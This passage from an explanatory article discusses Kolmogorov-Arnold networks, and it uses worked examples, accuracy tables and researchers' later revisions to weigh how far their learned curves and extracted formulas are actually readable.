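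A good example is the strip of four pixels that defeated every additive model, where the answer is yes if the two bright pixels are neighbours. A 4-1-1 KAN can solve this with four straight lines and one bent curve. Let the lines give the bright pixels 1, 2, 4 and 8 points from left to right, and add them up:

| Bright pixels | Total | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 3 | Yes |
| 1 and 3 | 5 | No |
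| 2 and 3 | 6 | Yes |
| 1 and 4 | 9 | No |
| 2 and 4 | 10 | No |
| 3 and 4 | 12 | Yes |

The last curve only has to be high at 3, 6 and 12 and low at 5, 9 and 10. All five curves are easy to plot, but few people would realise from four straight lines and a zigzag that the network detects neighbours. Points of 1, 3, 9 and 27 would work equally well with a different zigzag, so the curves also depend on how training happened to go.

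KANs have also learned different formulas for multiplication. In the original paper, a KAN used 2xy = (x + y)² − (x² + y²). In a later paper from the same group, a KAN used 4xy = (x + y)² − (x − y)². Both formulas are correct, but neither is immediately recognizable as multiplication.

Liu and colleagues' formulas for the knot signature show how readability falls as accuracy rises. They use three inputs, written μᵣ, μᵢ and λ:

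| Source of formula | Curves | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 3-1 KAN, which is a GAM | 3 | 62.6% |
| 3-1-1 KAN | 4 | 71.9% |
| 3-2-1 KAN | 8 | 84.0% |
| Mathematicians working with DeepMind | – | 83.1% |

The mathematicians' formula is λμᵣ / (μᵣ² + μᵢ²). The most accurate KAN formula is 0.9 percentage points more accurate, but it nests sines, tangents, arctangents and exponentials and contains more than 20 decimal constants, so a mathematician would learn much less from it. When the researchers themselves supplied the assumption that the answer was one polynomial divided by another, they got a formula that was 82.8% accurate and much closer to the mathematicians' formula.

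Replacing curves with named functions can also change the model. *Softly Symbolifying Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025) explains that the usual method fits those functions after training. In a harder version of the electron problem, the trained KAN was right 98.4% of the time and the automatically generated formula 97.1%. The formula is an interpretable model if it is short enough and is used to make the predictions, but if the KAN still makes them, the formula is a post-hoc explanation whose predictions sometimes differ from the KAN's.

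The formula in that example was too long to be useful, so Liu and colleagues described how a hypothetical student might simplify it. If she guessed that one input acts through a hyperbolic cosine, she would get a simpler formula that is about 97% accurate. If she used only squares and straight lines, the accuracy would be 95.4%. Physicists had already worked out the true formula, which does contain a hyperbolic cosine, so the example can't show how often a real student would guess correctly.

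### Replies and later versions

Liu and colleagues have accepted many of these limits. Their abstract at first claimed that KANs outperform MLPs "in terms of accuracy and interpretability". By February 2025 they had added "on small-scale AI + Science tasks". In slides for a conference that year, they granted that some functions may have no smooth representation even with extra layers, and that training may fail to find one that exists. Liu also added a note to the project's code page, *Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks (KANs)*, saying he had designed KANs with small problems from mathematics and physics in mind. He thought KANs and MLPs "cannot replace each other".

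Liu, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *KAN 2.0*, called the first paper's idea of interpretability "somewhat narrow", because it meant little more than extracting a formula. They argued that scientists may also learn from seeing which inputs matter and which act together. They added multiplication nodes, which let a network represent xy directly, and a tool that turns a known formula into a KAN for further training.

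Their experiments also show how much the result can depend on a network's random starting point. They gave a KAN two quantities, β and γ, that might explain how an object's mass changes with speed, although γ alone is enough. The network used only γ from one starting point but both quantities from another. The researchers then removed each quantity in turn and retrained the network. The error was 0.00065 without γ and 0.000002 without β, so they kept γ.

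Prediction error can't always identify the correct formula for a curve that a Kolmogorov–Arnold network has learned. In a problem about kinetic energy, the correct function was x^(−1/2), but x^(1/2) fitted the network's curve slightly better. The researchers chose x^(−1/2) because they knew that kinetic energy must grow without limit as an object approaches the speed of light. Someone studying an unfamiliar system couldn't make this kind of check.

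Liu and colleagues also reported that a KAN failed on a one-input, one-output problem about black holes. They had expected it to do better than an MLP, but the MLP reached a loss of 10⁻⁸ while the KAN got stuck at 10⁻³.

### Where one network has been accurate and readable

The knot network is probably the best example. It adds up 17 curves to get a single score, and 14 more curves convert that score into a rating for each possible signature. Liu and colleagues could see at a glance that only three inputs mattered much. A network with just those three has 17 curves in total, down from 31, and was right 78.2% of the time, about the same as DeepMind's MLP. But with one middle node, it is close to a GAM, and it is readable mostly because its first layer is a plain sum.

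KANs have also been accurate and fairly readable on the simpler electron problem and on data generated from short formulas. Physicists still use small KANs. *Many-body mobility edges in one dimension* (2026) applies a 4-5-1 network, with 25 curves, to a related electron problem. These tasks have few inputs, and the data usually come from equations or simulations with little noise.

Court, credit and medical records are noisier, and nobody expects a short equation to describe them exactly. A lender trying a KAN could start with a GAM, which is a KAN with one layer, and add a second layer only if it clearly improves accuracy on new cases. With a second layer, the lender would have to check whether anyone can still explain a refusal, because the model applies curves to sums of other curves.
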